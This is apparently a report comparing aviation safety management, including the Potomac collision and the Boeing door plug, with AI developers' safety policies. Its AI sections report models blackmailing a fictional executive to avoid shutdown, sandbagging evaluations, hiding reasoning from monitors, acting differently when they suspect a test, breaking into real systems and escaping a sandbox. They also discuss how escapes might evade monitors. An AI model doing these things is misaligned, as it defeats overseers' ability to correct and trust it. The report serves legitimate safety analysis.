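
A model might also deliberately underperform on an evaluation. OpenAI's *Safety overview* reports that Astra could do this when instructed to, without the company's monitors noticing. Astra was also less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to put incriminating information in its written reasoning, which the monitors read. OpenAI based these findings largely on tests in which it told the model to evade the monitors, so they don't show that Astra hides its abilities of its own accord. But they do mean that if a future model hid its abilities, a low score would be weak evidence that it was below a threshold.

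### Models that recognise a test

Models can also behave differently when they suspect that they are being tested. This matters more for judging whether a model will respect limits than for measuring what it can do, but developers now rely on both kinds of assessment. In 2025 Anthropic ran experiments in which models from several companies had the chance to blackmail a fictional executive who was about to shut them down. Claude Opus 4 did so in 55 percent of the runs where it stated that it thought the situation was real, and in 6.5 percent of those where it stated that it thought it was in a test. The comparison isn't controlled, because the grouping of runs depended on what the model happened to state.

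The same problem appeared in February 2026 with Claude Opus 4.6. According to Upstox, Anthropic reported a moderate effect, with the model generally complying more when it suspected an evaluation. The company didn't think this was keeping it from learning about important problems with the model. At that point it hadn't yet found the January incident in its transcripts, in which an early version of the same model had entered real systems. Anthropic missed the incident because it hadn't searched thoroughly, which isn't directly connected to how the model behaved under evaluation, but the company's confidence was premature.

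Astra's good results should be interpreted with similar care. OpenAI built a test from ExploitGym's hardest tasks, with tempting targets placed nearby. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, went after those targets in 56 percent of runs, while Astra never did. On 9 September, six days after the release, OpenAI added a caution to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). It said that the absence of failures in these tests doesn't establish that the model is reliable in other settings, partly because of OpenAI's findings about the model's awareness of being evaluated.

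In Anthropic's incidents, conversely, models treated real systems as part of a test. Anthropic at first largely accepted this as an honest mistake and described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models, but by September it had changed its mind. When its researchers showed other copies of Claude Mythos 5 the same evidence one piece at a time, without the rest of the transcript, those copies were much more likely to conclude that the systems were real. The original had apparently interpreted the evidence in whatever way let it continue. Its written reasoning would also have led one of Anthropic's new monitors to find nothing wrong.

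Anthropic's audits before release had given no warning of misbehaviour this serious. They had never included a cyber exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of a simulation with signs of the real world. Anthropic has since built one, and Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80 percent of runs. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in about 30 percent, but only after stating that the environment was simulated. That was true in this exercise, so Anthropic can't be sure how either model would behave in a real environment.

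## What has continuous safety management caught and missed in aviation?

### Does an SMS prevent accidents?

Most research on SMSs is about workplace injuries, and very little is about aviation. For *A Systematic Review of the Effectiveness of Safety Management Systems*, a study for the Australian Transport Safety Bureau, Thomas (2012) searched seven databases and found 2,009 articles. Only 37 of them measured how an SMS, or part of one, affected safety, and only three of those 37 came from aviation. Of the 37, 23 dealt with workplace injuries and 14 with rare catastrophes.

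Fifteen studies assessed workplace safety using objective measures such as injury rates, and most found that at least some parts of an SMS helped. Two, in manufacturing and the chemical industry, found significantly lower accident rates at companies with a certified SMS. But the studies differed on which parts helped. A study of Thai construction firms found that accident investigations and safety incentives did, among other things, while one of American manufacturers pointed to hazard identification and health promotion.

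The evidence on catastrophes was much thinner, with only four studies using objective data. In one, researchers used a standard audit to score the SMSs of hazardous industrial sites in Europe, and the scores predicted neither leaks nor injuries. Another linked lower accident rates on British offshore platforms to management commitment and health programmes. A third, in the United States, found only weak evidence that a company's everyday injury rate predicts its chance of a major accident, so a company with very few injuries could still be close to a disaster.

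Thomas concluded that SMSs appear to reduce accidents in high-risk industries. This slightly overstates the evidence, because most of the support comes from studies of injuries. It was still unclear whether SMSs reduce airline crashes.

### Why the effect is hard to isolate

Part of the problem is weak research. Only one of the 37 studies was a randomised trial, and it did not measure whether anybody was safer. Eighteen relied entirely on questionnaires, often asking the same people about both their company's safety efforts and the results. A manager who is proud of the safety programme will probably rate both highly. Companies that seek certification may also have been safer to begin with.

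Even with better research, the effect of an SMS on crashes would be hard to measure because crashes are so rare. Suppose an airline makes 500,000 flights a year and has a fatal accident once in every five million flights, or once in ten years on average. It introduces an SMS that halves the risk. The chance of no fatal accident in the next ten years is then e^(−0.5), or about 61 percent. Without the SMS it would have been e^(−1), or about 37 percent. A decade without a fatal accident is therefore only 1.6 times as likely with the SMS as without it, so it would be weak evidence that the SMS works. Researchers could pool many airlines, but every US airline had an SMS by 2018, so there is no longer a group without one to compare them with.

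Thomas compares SMSs to parachutes, which nobody has tested in a randomised trial. Some parts of an SMS need no trial either, because an organisation obviously has to find out what caused an accident to stop it from happening again. But this argument doesn't cover everything regulators have added over the years. The review warns that as the list of required activities grows, a company with a limited budget may spread its effort too thinly and neglect the activities that matter.

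### A hazard found on the ground

Case histories can at least show how an SMS works or fails. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents, describes a small success in its report *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026). PSA Airlines, a regional carrier, had the kind of SMS Part 5 requires. It tracked safety events as a rate per 10,000 flights and combined the more serious ones into an index. These included runway incursions, in which an aircraft or vehicle is on a runway when it shouldn't be.

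PSA knew it had a problem with runway incursions and with aircraft straying from their assigned paths on the ground at Reagan National in Washington, one of its most complex airports. Without waiting for an accident, it identified the places where these problems were most likely, which it called hotspots, and told its crews about them. But a warning to pilots is a fairly weak control, and nobody would know if it had prevented a collision.

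PSA's SMS found no heightened risk of a collision in the air at the same airport.

### The collision near Reagan National

On the evening of 29 January 2025, an Army Black Hawk helicopter and a PSA jet collided over the Potomac River, half a mile from the airport. All 67 people on the two aircraft died.

The helicopter was following Route 4, a charted path along the river's east bank, while the jet was approaching runway 33 from across the river. The route had a maximum altitude of 200 feet. A helicopter at that height over the shoreline would have passed only about 75 feet below an aircraft on a normal approach to runway 33, and closer still if it drifted over the water. The FAA hadn't designed the route to keep helicopters and landing aircraft apart. Controllers relied on the helicopter's pilots to see other aircraft and avoid them. The helicopter crew twice said that they had the jet in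 sight, but the NTSB concluded that they had never positively identified it. They were also flying above the route's limit, and the two aircraft collided at about 278 feet.

Afterwards, analysts at a data-sharing programme that the FAA runs with the industry counted close encounters between helicopters and airliners near the airport. Between October 2021 and December 2024, they found 15,214 encounters within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically, or about 390 a month. In 85 of them, the aircraft were within 1,500 feet horizontally and 200 feet vertically.

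Most of the 15,214 encounters were probably not near misses in the ordinary sense. The count came from radar and included cases in which the pilots could see each other and were following the rules. Even so, airliners regularly passed close to helicopters with little but the pilots' eyesight to protect them.

### Who had the data?

The NTSB found evidence of the danger in several separate systems, and no organisation outside the FAA could see most of it.

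| Record | Who could use it | What it contained |
|---|---|---|
| FAA flight-path data | The FAA's air traffic branch | 348 encounters within 500 feet on two helicopter routes, from 2018 to early 2025 |
| FAA risk-screening software | The air traffic branch and the data-sharing programme | 874 encounters flagged for review from June 2022 to May 2025 |
| Pilots' confidential reports | Airlines and the data-sharing programme | About 18 close calls with helicopters a year |
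| Cockpit traffic alerts | Airlines and the data-sharing programme | 5,328 lower-level alerts caused by helicopters from 2021 to 2024 |
| Army near-miss reports | The Army | None for the Washington area |

PSA couldn't see the FAA's data on how close the aircraft were getting. The Army didn't take part in the data-sharing programme or ask the FAA for data, and it didn't collect flight data from its own helicopters for safety purposes. If it had collected that data, it would probably have noticed that about half the flights on the northern part of Route 4 went above the altitude limit at least once. Civilian helicopter companies often didn't know that their aircraft were setting off alarms in airliners. One company changed its procedures when it found out, which suggests that simply notifying operators might have achieved a lot.

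The FAA's air traffic branch, the Air Traffic Organization, had access to nearly everything except the Army's records. It missed the danger partly because of the indicators it tracked. The national analyses combined all the traffic at each airport, so they didn't show what was special about helicopters at Reagan National. The airport had a lower rate of serious cockpit collision alerts than average, with 13.9 per 10,000 flights compared with 21.7 nationally. But the equipment suppresses those alerts when a descending aircraft is below 900 feet, to avoid false alarms near the ground, so the rate couldn't show the danger at the height where the collision happened.

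The risk-screening software did better, because it flagged individual encounters that looked dangerous. Reviewers then examined these 874 encounters largely to see whether anyone had broken a rule, and classified none of them as a near midair collision. The flight-path data could have shown the overall pattern, but the FAA hadn't used them to track close encounters before the accident.

### Controllers had asked for a change

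Tower staff had understood the danger for years. After a military helicopter and a regional jet nearly collided in the same area in 2013, a group of controllers proposed moving or removing the part of Route 4 next to the airport. The group made more proposals later, and its members couldn't recall senior management ever explaining why it hadn't adopted them. The group also asked the FAA to mark hotspots on the helicopter chart, including one at the site of the 2025 collision. The FAA refused because hotspots were for ground movements and didn't fit the specification for that kind of chart.

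FAA rules also required a review of helicopter routes every year, whether or not anyone had complained. The agency couldn't produce any record of having reviewed the Washington routes. The yearly deadline made no difference there, which suggests that fixed deadlines wouldn't solve the problem.

The NTSB strongly criticized the Air Traffic Organization's SMS. The system was well documented, but its data analysis and risk assessment "failed to recognize and mitigate that risk". Managers hadn't followed SMS principles, and some staff feared retaliation for raising safety concerns. A former quality specialist at the tower said management had often discouraged reports because they made the facility "look bad". Controllers gave a somewhat different account, saying they were comfortable using the confidential reporting system.

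The FAA's air traffic branch isn't subject to Part 5 and runs its SMS under the agency's internal orders. *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342* (Price, 2026), a presentation to the NTSB's board, points out that those orders didn't call for the branch to exchange hazard information with outside organisations, although the FAA requires airlines to do so. The Army was still introducing its own SMS. Until shortly before the accident, one full-time safety manager covered five battalions and could spend only half his time on flight safety.

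The FAA closed the section of Route 4 beside the airport within weeks of the accident.

### Boeing's missing bolts

Boeing's problem was closer to an AI developer's, because it arose while the company was making the product. On 5 January 2024, a door plug, a panel that fills an unused exit, came off an Alaska Airlines 737 at nearly 15,000 feet. Seven passengers and a flight attendant had minor injuries. NTSB's *In-Flight Separation of Left Mid Exit Door Plug, Alaska Airlines Flight 1282* (2025) explains that four bolts had been missing since the aircraft left the factory. Workers had opened the plug so that others could repair rivets, and somebody closed it without the bolts.

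Boeing required anyone who disturbed a finished part to create a removal record, which would have listed the steps for putting the part back and called for an inspection. Nobody created one in this case. The instructions were more than 50 pages long and contained more words about when a record was unnecessary than about when it was required.

Boeing knew that the instructions caused trouble and substantially revised them 11 times between 2013 and 2023. From 2018 to 2023, they came up in 16 cases of Boeing failing to comply with regulations, nine of which it had reported itself. Each time, Boeing proposed a remedy, such as a quality alert or a training session, and the FAA accepted it. In SMS terms, safety assurance repeatedly identified an ineffective control, but the corrections didn't work.

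Boeing also missed a change that should have led to a new risk assessment. In 2022, while increasing production, it hired people with no manufacturing experience to replace workers who had left, and the NTSB criticised it for not assessing the risks. None of the door specialists on duty when the door plug was opened had ever opened one, and the colleague who normally did the job was on leave.

### An SMS that existed mainly on paper

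According to the Office of Senator Cantwell, a 2015 settlement with the FAA required Boeing to adopt an SMS. A panel of experts appointed under a law passed after the 737 MAX crashes reviewed how well it was working, reading more than 4,000 pages of documents and carrying out over 250 interviews. The FAA's *Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review Report*, from February 2024, says that Boeing's procedures matched the ICAO and FAA frameworks. But the procedures were complicated and kept changing, many employees didn't understand their part in the system, and people at every level knew little about the safety measurements.

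Some details suggest why. Boeing tracked how many employees had completed SMS training, but not whether they had learned anything. When it revised its main SMS manual, it described the changes only as "Major Rewrite". Product safety made up about 4 percent of the annual bonus executives earned for 2022. In *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024), the FAA agreed with all 53 of the panel's recommendations.

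The accident investigators reached a view similar to the panel's, though the panel wasn't investigating the door plug. NTSB's *Boeing’s Inadequate ‘Training, Guidance and Oversight’ Led to Mid-Exit Door Plug Blowout* says the company's voluntary SMS was inadequate in the two years before the accident and had no formal FAA oversight. Boeing wasn't yet subject to Part 5 and has until 2027 to comply. Its failure, like the Army's, is therefore weak evidence against a mature SMS under a regulator's supervision. It is better evidence that a company can document an SMS properly without changing much on the factory floor, which is a reason to be wary of judging AI developers by their published policies.

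### Plenty of reviews, but no decision

The FAA and Boeing both collected information about a danger and had people whose job was to review it. But neither had a level of bad results at which somebody had to stop.

The FAA and Boeing both used thresholds, but passing one led only to more analysis. The FAA's software used a numerical threshold to decide which encounters to send to reviewers. Boeing tracked production with many indicators and looked further only when one passed its threshold, an approach the NTSB called inherently reactive. None of the 874 flagged encounters led to the closure of Route 4, and the 16 compliance cases at Boeing led to revisions and training while aircraft kept leaving the factory.

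An ordinary alert level might not have helped either. ICAO's usual method compares an indicator with its own past average, so a route with about 390 close encounters every month would look normal. The FAA would have needed an absolute limit, based on how close an airliner and a helicopter should routinely come to each other. It couldn't have set one, because it had no standard definition of a close encounter. The NTSB has recommended that the FAA adopt one and publish the data. That would make a limit possible, but the recommendation doesn't cover what should happen when there are too many encounters.

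An if-then commitment would have supplied the missing step. The FAA could have publicly promised that if airliners and helicopters came within 500 feet of each other more than a set number of times a month, it would close the route until it completed a new assessment. Managers under pressure to keep traffic moving might still have ignored the promise, as they apparently ignored the annual review. But breaking a specific public commitment is harder than leaving a proposal unanswered.

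### What if there are no small events to learn from?

The main objection to borrowing from aviation is that an SMS relies on data from small events, and the worst AI harms may not be preceded by any. An airline has unstable approaches every month and can see whether a new procedure reduces them. A model that helps somebody release a pathogen might do so once, with no minor outbreaks beforehand. *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* (Simpson, Ortega and Trager, 2025) relies partly on incident statistics to draw lessons for AI developers from voluntary safety schemes in aviation and nuclear power, but there are no such statistics for kinds of harm that haven't yet occurred.

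A clean record also proves less than people tend to think. Suppose a developer runs a model *n* times and sees no harmful event. If each run independently has a probability *p* of producing one, the chance of a clean record is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95 percent upper bound on *p* is the value at which that chance falls to 5 percent:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

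After 3,000 clean runs, the true rate could therefore still be as high as 1 in 1,000. If customers used the model a million times a day, that rate would mean 1,000 harmful events a day. To bring the bound down to one in a million, the developer would need three million clean runs.

Aviation has the same difficulty with its strictest targets. To show by experience alone that a failure happens less than once in a billion flight hours, aircraft would have to fly three billion hours without that failure. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would take 1,000 years to do this. Engineers instead have to calculate the risk from the failure rates of parts they can test.

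The formula also gives too low a bound on the failure rate in AI tests, because the runs are seldom independent. If the 3,000 runs are 100 attempts at each of 30 tasks, and the result depends mostly on the task, the developer has closer to 30 independent trials. With 30 trials, the bound is 3/30, or 10 percent. The formula understates the risk further when an attacker searches for the one request that works instead of picking requests at random.

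A new model weakens the inference further, because the clean runs came from the old one. If the developer assumes that the new model's rate is at most *k* times the old model's, the bound becomes 3*k*/*n*. With *k* = 10, the 3,000 clean runs rule out only rates above 1 in 100. But *k* is a guess, and rates can change a lot between models. In OpenAI's test with tempting targets, the failure rate fell from over half for GPT-5.6 Sol to zero for Astra, and it could presumably also rise with a new model.

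### Counting precursors

One reply is that disasters usually have precursors, which are common enough to count. The NTSB makes this argument about Boeing, citing research from the 1930s that each serious accident follows several minor incidents and even more near misses. Thomas gives a reason for caution, finding that injury rates are only weakly linked to major accidents. A factory can reduce cuts and bruises without making an explosion less likely, so a useful precursor has to be an early step toward the disaster itself, rather than whatever goes wrong most often.

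The reports from Reagan National meet that standard. Pilots and controllers had described helicopters above their altitude limit, evasive manoeuvres on the approach to runway 33, and one controller doing two jobs. All three were present on the night of the collision. The 2026 incidents in which AI models broke into real systems during tests are useful precursors of the same kind.

Even so, estimating the risk of disaster from a count of precursors requires knowing how often precursors lead to disaster. At the end of 2024, the FAA could have known of 85 very close encounters in just over three years, with no collision. By the same rule, the share of such encounters that end in a collision could still have been as high as 3/85, or about 3.5 percent. With a little over two encounters a month, that rate would produce almost one collision a year. The count showed where the danger was and could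 have shown whether it was growing, but it couldn't show that the danger was small.

Developers can reduce the number of test runs they need by testing the later steps separately. Suppose a model leaves its permitted area in 30 of 3,000 test runs, or 1 percent. Testers then stage 300 such escapes, and an automated monitor catches them all, so it probably misses no more than 1 percent. Multiplying the two rates shows that unnoticed escapes happen in roughly 1 in 10,000 runs at most. This takes 3,300 runs, while testing directly would take 30,000 runs without an unnoticed escape.

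The multiplication works only if the monitor is as good at catching real escapes as staged ones. A model clever enough to escape may also be better at hiding it, so the true escape rate could be much higher. Safeguards can fail together in aviation too. Before the collision over the Potomac, darkness and city lights made it hard for either crew to see the other aircraft, and the jet was too low for its pilots to get an alert to climb or descend.

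An SMS can also find hazards by analyzing the system rather than counting events, so it can catch some before anything has gone wrong. Anyone with the charts could have worked out the 75-foot gap between Route 4 and the approach to runway 33 without radar records. AI developers can do the same kind of analysis, although they understand their models far less well than engineers understand an aircraft's flight path.

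### What large logs can add

The other reply is that AI developers can have far more evidence than most industries do. A developer can record what a model was asked, what it answered and which tools it used. It can also search old records for a danger nobody had thought of at the time, as Anthropic did when it looked for further break-ins. The Army couldn't have done anything similar, because it had no programme for analysing its helicopters' flight data.

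This is an advantage, but the FAA also had years of radar data. Within weeks of the collision, analysts could supply a count of close encounters, but nobody had asked for one earlier. A log is useful for safety only if somebody decides what to look for and has time to look.

Some failures also leave no record for an auditor to find. At Boeing, the error was that a worker didn't create one. Similarly, if thieves copied an AI model's weights and ran it on their own computers, the developer's logs wouldn't show how they used it.

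## Why did AI developers change their policies in 2026?

Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, months before it learned that its models had broken into real systems. It had decided that its old promises were too burdensome to keep alone and were distorting its risk assessments. OpenAI began its changes after the Hugging Face break-in, having discovered that its rules barely covered the stage of work at which the harm occurred.

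### Anthropic's version 3

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that would keep the risk acceptable. Many readers took this as a promise to pause if the safeguards fell behind. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, removed that language. Anthropic made two small revisions in April and one in May. The fourth, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), followed on 8 July and appears to be the latest.

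The new policy has separate columns for what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals and what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic campaigns for the industry-wide measures but won't commit to following them on its own. For its highest threshold, it recommends that every developer make a strong argument that even a team backed by a leading state couldn't cause a catastrophe much more easily by using or stealing the developer's model. Anthropic's own plan for that threshold is to research better security, monitor its internal work more closely, test its models' behaviour and report publicly.

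| Subject | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.4 (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards not ready | Temporary measures, or else withdraw the model or pause training | Explain publicly why going ahead is justified, or choose to pause |
| Safeguards for future models | A safety level for each threshold, though Anthropic never defined ASL-4 | Goals on a public roadmap, which Anthropic can change |
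| Timing of full assessments | After a large rise in ability or six months of accumulated improvements | Every three to six months |
| Protection of model weights against states | Required at the top research threshold | Recommended for the whole industry |
| Main dangers | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and automated AI research | Chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by misaligned models, and automated research |

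Anthropic kept its existing protections, and it promises to maintain at least ASL-3 for models that could help with chemical or biological weapons. The change affects protections it has yet to build. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by Williams and Freund published by the research organisation GovAI, points out that Anthropic used to start from strict requirements that it could relax if a rival didn't match them, but now starts from looser ones and tightens them if its rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead.

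An appendix still commits Anthropic to delay under two conditions. The first applies if Anthropic is about to have a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses its threshold for automated AI research, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. Anthropic will then delay until it can make a strong argument that the risk of catastrophe is contained. The second applies if every competitor with such a model can make that argument and Anthropic can't. Both conditions depend on information about competitors that Anthropic expects it often won't have, so neither is likely to cause many delays.

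### What a Risk Report requires

A Risk Report covers every model Anthropic has released. It also covers internal models whose risks from misalignment or automated research significantly exceed those in an earlier report, including any model Anthropic uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research. For each danger, Anthropic estimates the risk that remains after its safeguards, judges whether a threshold has been crossed, and explains why the benefits justify going ahead.

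The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve the report. If they rely heavily on the argument that other companies' models would create much of the risk anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve it. At least 200 employees get the unredacted version, which gives people who know the work a chance to object.

Anthropic must also review its own past decisions, a process close to safety assurance at an airline. If it began using a powerful model internally between two reports, it must explain in the next one how it made that decision and whether the decision still looks reasonable given what has happened since. It must also list noteworthy departures from the safeguards it described in the previous report and any roadmap goals it missed.

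Anthropic must produce an extra analysis between reports in two cases. The first is the release of a model significantly more capable than any whose risks it has already analysed in public. The second is a finding that an internal model could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research, in which case Anthropic has 30 days to publish the analysis. The second rule covers the months before a release, when Anthropic may already be using the model to write code and run experiments.

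These extra analyses matter because the latest full report could be seven months out of date. It may describe the company as it was 30 days before publication, and the next report may come six months later. At METR's doubling time of 3.6 months, AI ability would grow almost fourfold in those seven months.

Neither event is an accident or a failed safeguard, whereas a failing control is enough to start a new assessment under Part 5. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy requires an extra analysis only when a new model would change the existing analysis, and it generally leaves changes in safeguards to the next regular report. Anthropic published several accounts of its 2026 incidents before the next regular report, but the policy didn't require them.

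### Why Anthropic gave up the promise

Holden Karnofsky, who had helped to invent if-then commitments, joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 and led the rewrite. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026), he argues that it corrects design flaws. But he credits the old policy with getting many teams with different priorities to cooperate on a difficult but achievable goal, blocking jailbreaks for weapons-related requests. He believes they wouldn't otherwise have done this so thoroughly.

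Most people understood the next security goals, ASL-4 and ASL-5, to mean protecting model weights from state-backed thieves. Anthropic's leaders thought they had a reasonable chance of reaching the capabilities that would trigger these requirements within two years, and Karnofsky saw no way to have the security ready by then without pausing, possibly for years. Staff could either take on ambitious projects that might fail or make small improvements and hope that the requirement didn't apply soon. Karnofsky also worries that the focus on protecting weights drew effort away from duller security work across the company. The break-ins that Anthropic discovered in July, which happened because test machines were online by mistake, seem to justify that worry.

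Karnofsky's argument about incentives deserves the most attention because it could apply to any company that sets its own penalties. Anthropic staff who declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds would have triggered a pause that might badly damage the company. Karnofsky felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models lacked the relevant abilities or that safeguards were on track. He doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable decisions as a result, but he wanted to remove the pressure.

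A simple model shows how strong the effect could be. Suppose that declaring a threshold crossed costs the company *C*, and that failing to declare a real crossing costs it *L*. If *p* is the probability that the model has crossed, a declaration is in the company's interest only when *pL* > *C*, or

*p* > *C*/*L*

If a pause costs 80 units and a missed crossing costs 100, the company gains from a declaration only when it is more than 80 percent sure that the threshold has been crossed. If a declaration leads only to extra analysis costing 5 units, the figure falls to 5 percent. A costly pause therefore gave Anthropic a strong reason to resist the burden of proof in version 2.2. Much of the harm from a missed crossing would also fall on other people, which makes the company's own *L* smaller and raises the certainty it needs before a declaration benefits it.

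The pressure matters most when the evidence is unclear, as it was by February. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 hadn't reached the lower of its two research thresholds, but said that ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgement than it wanted. The evidence on the weapons threshold was no clearer. Nine months after Anthropic activated ASL-3, and despite a large randomised trial, Karnofsky still saw no compelling evidence that the risk was high. He calls this the "grey zone" and expects companies to spend a long time in it. He argues that a company that paused there would look alarmist and persuade nobody.

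### Would one company's pause make the world safer?

Anthropic officially justifies its change by citing a collective action problem. It argues that the public faces the combined risk from all developers, and that if Anthropic stopped while others continued, the least careful company would set the pace of development. Anthropic says it would also lose influence and the ability to study the most advanced models.

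If, for illustration, five developers each had an independent 2 percent chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year, the combined risk would be 1 − 0.98^5, or 9.6 percent. If one paused and nothing else changed, the combined risk would fall to 7.8 percent. To leave it unchanged, the pause would have to raise each of the other four developers' risk to about 2.5 percent, since 1 − 0.975^4 is also 9.6 percent. That could happen if customers and researchers moved to less careful companies, but a pause could equally lead those companies to slow down. Nobody has measured this, so Anthropic's claim is plausible but unproven.

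Judging each company by the risk it adds can also be dangerous. Each of the five could truthfully say that stopping would reduce the total risk by less than two percentage points, and by that reasoning all of them would continue. Anthropic partly addresses this with a rule that it must acknowledge high absolute risk even when its own contribution is small.

Karnofsky doesn't see the race as a coordination problem like the prisoner's dilemma, in which every company would prefer a joint slowdown but fears being the only one to slow down. He believes some companies close behind the leaders would treat a rival's pause as an opportunity. If he is right, an offer to stop when others stop won't be enough, and governments will have to make the rules. Williams and Freund accept that the collective action problem is real, but they think Anthropic's reasoning should lead it to campaign harder for regulation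 than it had so far.

### The case against the change

A critic commenting below Karnofsky's post called the change a broken promise. He recalled Anthropic employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. He said he had also warned them that protecting the weights from states was unrealistic, and that they had dismissed the warning. This is one person's recollection, but Karnofsky accepts that many people took the policy as a binding commitment and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression. The original policy already let Anthropic revise it and included a narrow exception for extreme emergencies, which Anthropic widened in 2024.

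The critic's second point is harder to answer. If Anthropic's experts were badly wrong about what security they could achieve, outsiders have reason to doubt their estimates of less familiar risks, such as a model having hidden goals.

The main practical objection, raised by Williams and Freund, is that under the new policy Anthropic could publicly report that a model's risk is unacceptably high and justify releasing it anyway. They expect this to attract much less attention than a pause or an open breach of a promise to pause, so the new policy makes it more likely that Anthropic will release a model with unacceptable risks. A pause would also have been a believable signal that the company was worried, because it would have hurt the company.

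Even so, their view of the policy improved as they studied it. They had already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and the old exception for less careful rivals had made its promise to do so conditional. If Anthropic had kept the promise and used the exception, it would have had a reason to play down the risk its models added. They preferred that it drop the promise openly and add new forms of disclosure. They also valued the coverage of internal models, which no other leading developer was reporting on in such a structured way.

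Williams and Freund still worry that Anthropic is mostly checking its own work. It writes the roadmap, judges its progress and decides what to redact. The policy requires an outside review only when a report covers a highly capable model and the public version omits information readers would need to judge the risk, or when the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for one. Williams and Freund suggest inexpensive commitments that Anthropic could have made without waiting for rivals, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or board approval before releasing models above a certain level. They also fear that other companies will copy the weaker promises but not the reports.

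Karnofsky concedes that the policy doesn't force a company to write a good report. He is relying on committed employees and on outsiders who compare what companies publish.

### What the first reports and the roadmap produced

Anthropic published its first Risk Report alongside the new policy in February. In the report, the company said that it balances risk reduction against business needs. It could hardly have said this so openly under a policy that based its safeguards on an acceptable level of risk.

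The August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) focuses its discussion of misalignment mainly on Claude Mythos 5 and a second, unnamed model. Anthropic judged that the expected harm from known misalignment was low, and that it was "very unlikely" that either model had severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody had noticed. But if one did, Anthropic considered it only "somewhat likely" that its safeguards would prevent a catastrophe. A pass-or-fail finding on a threshold would not have revealed that weakness in the safeguards.

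Anthropic based the "very unlikely" judgement on four weaker judgements, drawn from earlier models, experiments with deliberately corrupted training, the training methods it had used, and tests of the models' behaviour. This is reasonable if the four kinds of evidence are independent. If each reduced the odds of hidden misalignment by a factor of three, together they would reduce them by a factor of 81. But a model that recognises tests could distort the evidence from both the behavioural tests and earlier models. If those two counted as one piece of evidence, the factor would be 27. Anthropic lists test awareness among the report's limitations, along with the possibility that abilities change suddenly as models grow.

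By September, Anthropic had concluded that its models' behaviour in the break-ins was worse than it first thought. An assessment of "known misalignment" can therefore go out of date within weeks, even without a new model.

The roadmap has produced clearer results. In February, Anthropic set a goal of finding jailbreaks at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find weaknesses. It was only moderately confident of succeeding by January 2027. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it reached the goal on 6 October with an automated system, which it compared with bounties run between April and September. By April it had also launched its experimental security projects and finished a review of how long it keeps data.

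These results support Karnofsky's view that a public goal can motivate people without the threat of a pause. However, Anthropic chose goals that it thought it could reach, and it decided for itself whether it had reached them. The results don't show how it would treat a goal that conflicted with a release date.

### Anthropic declares a threshold crossed

In November, Anthropic reached the threshold for automated research, which would have been very burdensome to cross under the old policy. The threshold had been hard to define, and Anthropic had revised it in both April and July. One way to reach it is for AI to double the pace of AI progress. In Anthropic's example, if a normal year brings a ninefold gain from more computing power and better algorithms, a year at double the pace would bring an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). The July revision clarified that a steady or slowing overall pace would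 not count, even if AI was doing a great deal to sustain it.

*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) traces Anthropic's statements in its prospectus, the document investors receive before a company sells shares to the public. Anthropic first wrote that it might soon meet the threshold. On 9 November, it assessed its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, as below the threshold, though with some uncertainty. The next day, it amended the prospectus to say that it had met the threshold, based on its rate of progress and what it expected from future models. The two findings are consistent because the policy counts an expected doubling as well as an observed one.

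Once a declaration no longer required a pause, Anthropic made one early and on incomplete evidence, as the incentive argument would lead us to expect. But a company selling shares also has strong legal reasons to disclose important risks, so the prospectus may explain the timing just as well as the new policy does.

Read literally, the policy also didn't require an outside review when Anthropic declared that it was entering its most dangerous category. The requirement applies to reports on a highly capable *model*, and Anthropic hadn't yet found that any particular model met the definition.

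Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported on 30 November that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security work could keep up. Since version 3.1, Anthropic's policy has stated explicitly that the company may pause whenever it thinks this appropriate. The pause is good evidence that Anthropic kept this option open after giving up its promise to pause. However, the pause covers only general release, whereas the old promise also covered training, and Anthropic can end the pause without meeting any condition in its policy.

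### OpenAI works on the stage that failed

By August, OpenAI had announced that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework. In September it paused training again. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models after an AI agent escaped from a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to contain it. OpenAI later said the pause had "a real competitive cost".

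On 28 September OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. The paper proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for successful behaviour. Ideally the documentation would amount to a safety case, but OpenAI treated this as a long-term aim. It doubted that such arguments could yet be as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, given the unexpected complexity that each new level of capability brings.

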